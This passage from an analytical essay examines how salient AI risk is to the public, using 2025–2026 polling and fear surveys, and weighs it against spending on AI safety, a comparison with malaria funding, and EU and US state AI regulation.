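Polls measure salience best when they let people choose the subject. About 90 years ago, George Gallup first asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Newsbomb's *Gallup* explains that the question is useful because people answer in their own words. In 2025 Gallup asked it in 107 countries. On average, 23 per cent of adults named the economy, more than twice the share that named any of the next most common answers, which were work, politics and security. AI was not among these four. About a third of Americans named politics and government, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026).

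Gallup carried out those interviews before the events of 2026, but open questions put to voters since then have produced broadly similar results. When the Pew Research Center asked an open question ahead of the November elections, government ethics came second to the economy, with 9 per cent, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. AI therefore had at most 9 per cent, and probably less. Yet half the people Pew surveyed said they were seriously concerned about how AI would affect the economy.

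AI ranks higher among voters' concerns when pollsters list it as an option. In a September Emerson College poll on the issues that mattered to voters, the war with Iran came first, and AI came just behind immigration and petrol prices. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the Associated Press and NORC still found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

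Surveys of voters in the election itself produced similar results. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters, most of whom thought the economy or the state of democracy was the top issue facing the country. In the exit poll published by CBS News (2026), voters who picked one issue from a list also put the economy first and democracy second.

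However, AI had become a local issue. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities did not want one in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby, so the opposition was partly about AI, not only electricity and water.

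### The fear survey

Chapman University's annual survey of American fears is harder to classify. Respondents rate how afraid they are of each item on a long list, and the survey ranks the items by the share who are afraid or very afraid. The ranking looks like a measure of salience, but it is built from answers about belief, because respondents never have to choose one fear over another.

The 2026 survey questioned 1,221 adults online between 7 and 21 April, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Fear of corrupt officials came first, as it has for years, at 61.1 per cent. Fear that AI would harm the political process came third, at 51.9 per cent, and fear that it would harm the economy came seventh, at 49.7 per cent. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) noted that both AI fears ranked above climate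 change and not having enough money for the future.

AI entered the top ten for the first time, as headlines announced, but that makes the change sound larger than it was, because these two questions were new to the survey. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) reports that 49.2 per cent were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, almost exactly the share who feared for the economy a year later.

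The threshold for the top ten has also fallen. In Chapman University's *What Scares You?* (2024), biological warfare came tenth with 52.5 per cent, so the leading AI fear of 2026 would have missed that list. The order within the 2026 list is also uncertain, because the margin of error is nearly four points either way. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* calls the places from third to tenth a toss-up.

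The survey's date is more informative than its ranking, because about half of Americans were already afraid of AI in April, three months before the first company disclosed a break-in and five months before Coxon resigned. People who used AI at least once a week were somewhat less afraid of its effect on politics than people who never used it (46 per cent against 55 per cent). Using AI may reassure people, or people who fear AI may avoid using it.

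### Why a common worry is rarely a first answer

It can be true both that 73 per cent of people worry about AI and that fewer than 10 per cent name it unprompted. If 100 voters all worried most about living costs and second most about AI, none would name AI when asked for the most important problem, but all would say yes when asked whether they worried about it.

People rate many issues as important when a survey lists them, as Gallup's October survey of 1,057 registered voters illustrates. Half called the economy extremely important to their vote, half said the same of healthcare, and 47 per cent said so of the war with Iran. Climate change came last of the 11 topics and still got 29 per cent, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. That is more than three times the share who named government ethics, the second most common answer to Pew's open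 question.

A poll question can also create an opinion. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up, and about a third gave an opinion. Most people have heard a good deal about AI, but some of those who say they are somewhat concerned may not have thought about human survival before they were asked.

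Gallup asks about the most important problem facing the country *today*, and most of what people fear from AI lies in the future. Many also expect AI to harm other people rather than themselves. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27 per cent of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier but far below the half who feared AI's effect on the workforce in general. People who blame AI for their troubles may not name it. A graduate who can't find work will probably say "jobs", and a family with a higher electricity bill will say "the cost of living".

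Psychologists' explanations for why people underrate unfamiliar dangers may also apply, but ordinary reasons, such as competition for attention from a war, rising prices and a constitutional quarrel, already explain most of the gap. Low salience therefore doesn't show that people have failed to understand AI. But while salience is low, politicians can probably ignore the subject without losing many votes, except in places where someone wants to build a data centre.

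### People and money

Few people work on preventing an AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100, but considers this too low because the analysis included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from AGI. It compares this with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental charities, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization.

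These comparisons are rough. Much of the Nature Conservancy's work is looking after land, so not all its rangers should be counted as working on the gravest risks from climate change. The estimate for AI leaves out many people whose work would help in an emergency, such as security engineers and the staff of laboratories that screen orders for DNA. But even with these corrections, AI safety would be unlikely to count as a large field.

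Spending on AI safety is harder to estimate because AI companies don't publish comparable figures for their safety teams. Rough estimates from the mid-2020s put philanthropic spending at around $100 million a year, and the British government's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year. In February 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest about $320 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips, and their plans have grown since. If everyone together spent $1 billion a year on safety, which is a generous assumption, that would be about 0.3 per cent of the $320 billion.

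People who think AI is neglected often cite this ratio, but one would expect a gap even in a very cautious industry, because data centres are expensive and safety research mostly needs salaries. The $320 billion also shows that investors think AI is important, though more as an opportunity than as a danger.

Malaria is a better comparison because malaria spending is also meant to save lives. The world spends about $4 billion a year fighting malaria, or about $6,700 for each of the roughly 600,000 annual deaths. At $1 billion a year, AI safety would get $2,500 for each of the 400,000 annual deaths implied by the superforecasters' extinction estimate, and about $12 for each death implied by Hubinger's estimate.

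On this measure, the two problems would get equal treatment if the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 were about 0.15 per cent. The sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put it at 0.12 per cent, so even on their estimate AI safety does not get much more than its share. If spending on AI safety is only $100 million a year, equal treatment would require a chance of only about 0.015 per cent.

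The calculation leaves out solvability, so it is only a starting point. Someone who thinks alignment research achieves nothing should not fund more of it, however high the risk.

### What governments have made compulsory

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and duties for companies that make general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU has moved to delay the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications.

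The United States has no comparable federal law. Sanders's bill has not moved, and the White House accord is voluntary. Some states have acted instead:

- California passed a narrower law in September 2025, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Large developers must publish how they deal with catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.
- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires similar plans and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
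- Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy in August 2025. Since January 2026, another of its laws has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

The California and New York laws mostly require companies to document their work and report problems to officials. These requirements are useful because governments heard late about some of the incidents of 2026, but neither law limits how capable a model may be. The Illinois laws are much more specific, because a legislator can say exactly what an AI therapist must not do. Nobody has yet written an equally clear rule for a superintelligence, apart from a ban.

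Whether this response counts as slow depends on the starting point. 80,000 Hours points out that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris climate agreement. The Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT appeared, and the Act came into force less than two years after. Legislators have therefore been quicker on AI than on climate if we count from ChatGPT's release, but slower if we count from Turing's lecture.

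### The case for "too little"

On 21 September, Bill Gates told an interviewer that President Trump was "in the place that everybody else is in", wondering whether AI is just like earlier technologies. According to CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* (2026), he added, "Most of society is still not aware of how quickly it's moving."

In polls, 64 per cent of Americans say AI is developing too fast, but people can believe this without knowing how fast it is developing. To test Gates's claim, a pollster would have to ask people what the newest systems can do and score their answers. The best substitute is the record of forecasters, who follow AI more closely than most people. Even the superforecasters of 2022 did not expect AI's gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad, so the public probably underestimates the pace too. Gates is therefore probably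 right about what people know, although many people already believe that AI is dangerous.

His case is weaker on salience. AI ranks low when people choose their own answers, but that is a mistake only if AI should rank above living costs and a war. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate should think it does. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably see nothing wrong with voters who worry about AI but vote on food prices.

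The case that AI's significance is under-recognised is strongest on resources. The comparison with malaria supports more spending even at the superforecasters' estimate, so one doesn't have to agree with MIRI to think that a few thousand people is a small number for this problem. Anyone who rejects such estimates altogether can still favour more work on the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which also need money and staff.

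Government action also falls short of what people say they want. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent were against it. No federal law requires this. Support would probably fall in a real campaign, once opponents had raised China and jobs, but it would have to fall a long way before most voters no longer wanted the requirement. Politicians may doubt that they would gain from taking up the issue. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

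### The case for "too much"

People who think AI gets too much attention argue that the attention follows dramatic statements rather than evidence. The economist Anthony Downs described the pattern in 1972, using pollution as his main example. A striking event alarms the public, and people demand a solution, discover how much it would cost, and turn to a newer problem, often before anyone has solved the old one.

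Some of what happened in September 2026 fits Downs's account. Coxon's resignation attracted far more notice than the break-ins, although the break-ins were better evidence of what AI systems do. Politico's pollsters began work the day after Amodei published his essay, so they may have measured alarm near its peak. The 17 per cent of respondents who said that destruction was almost certain hold a view that very few experts would defend.

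But most of the worry came before the dramatic statements. Chapman University's interviewers found it in April, and pollsters found it in 2023. In a Public First poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. The statements seem to have given people new reasons for a fear many of them already had. As a claim about what people believe, over-recognition therefore describes a sizeable minority better than the public as a whole.

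The salience data give little support to the complaint that other problems lose out. Americans fear AI more than climate change, and climate change came last on Gallup's list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). But the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led that list, and any of these could have pushed climate change down without AI. Hoes and Gilardi also found little sign in their experiments that fear of one danger displaces concern about another. There are better examples of displacement among specialists. 80,000 Hours has stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to AI, so a young graduate who might have worked on malaria will hear less about it there.

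It would be hard to argue that the world spends too much on making AI safe unless the danger is close to zero. Huang thinks it is zero, so for him almost any spending on preventing extinction is waste. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that firms will take decades to reorganise around AI, some of the AI companies' data centres may never pay for themselves, and the investors who stand to gain from AI would have overestimated its significance.

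National governments have not panicked either. The strongest action has been local votes to restrict data centres. These do little about the fears people describe to pollsters, because a company blocked in one county can build in another, and the model it trains there will be no safer.
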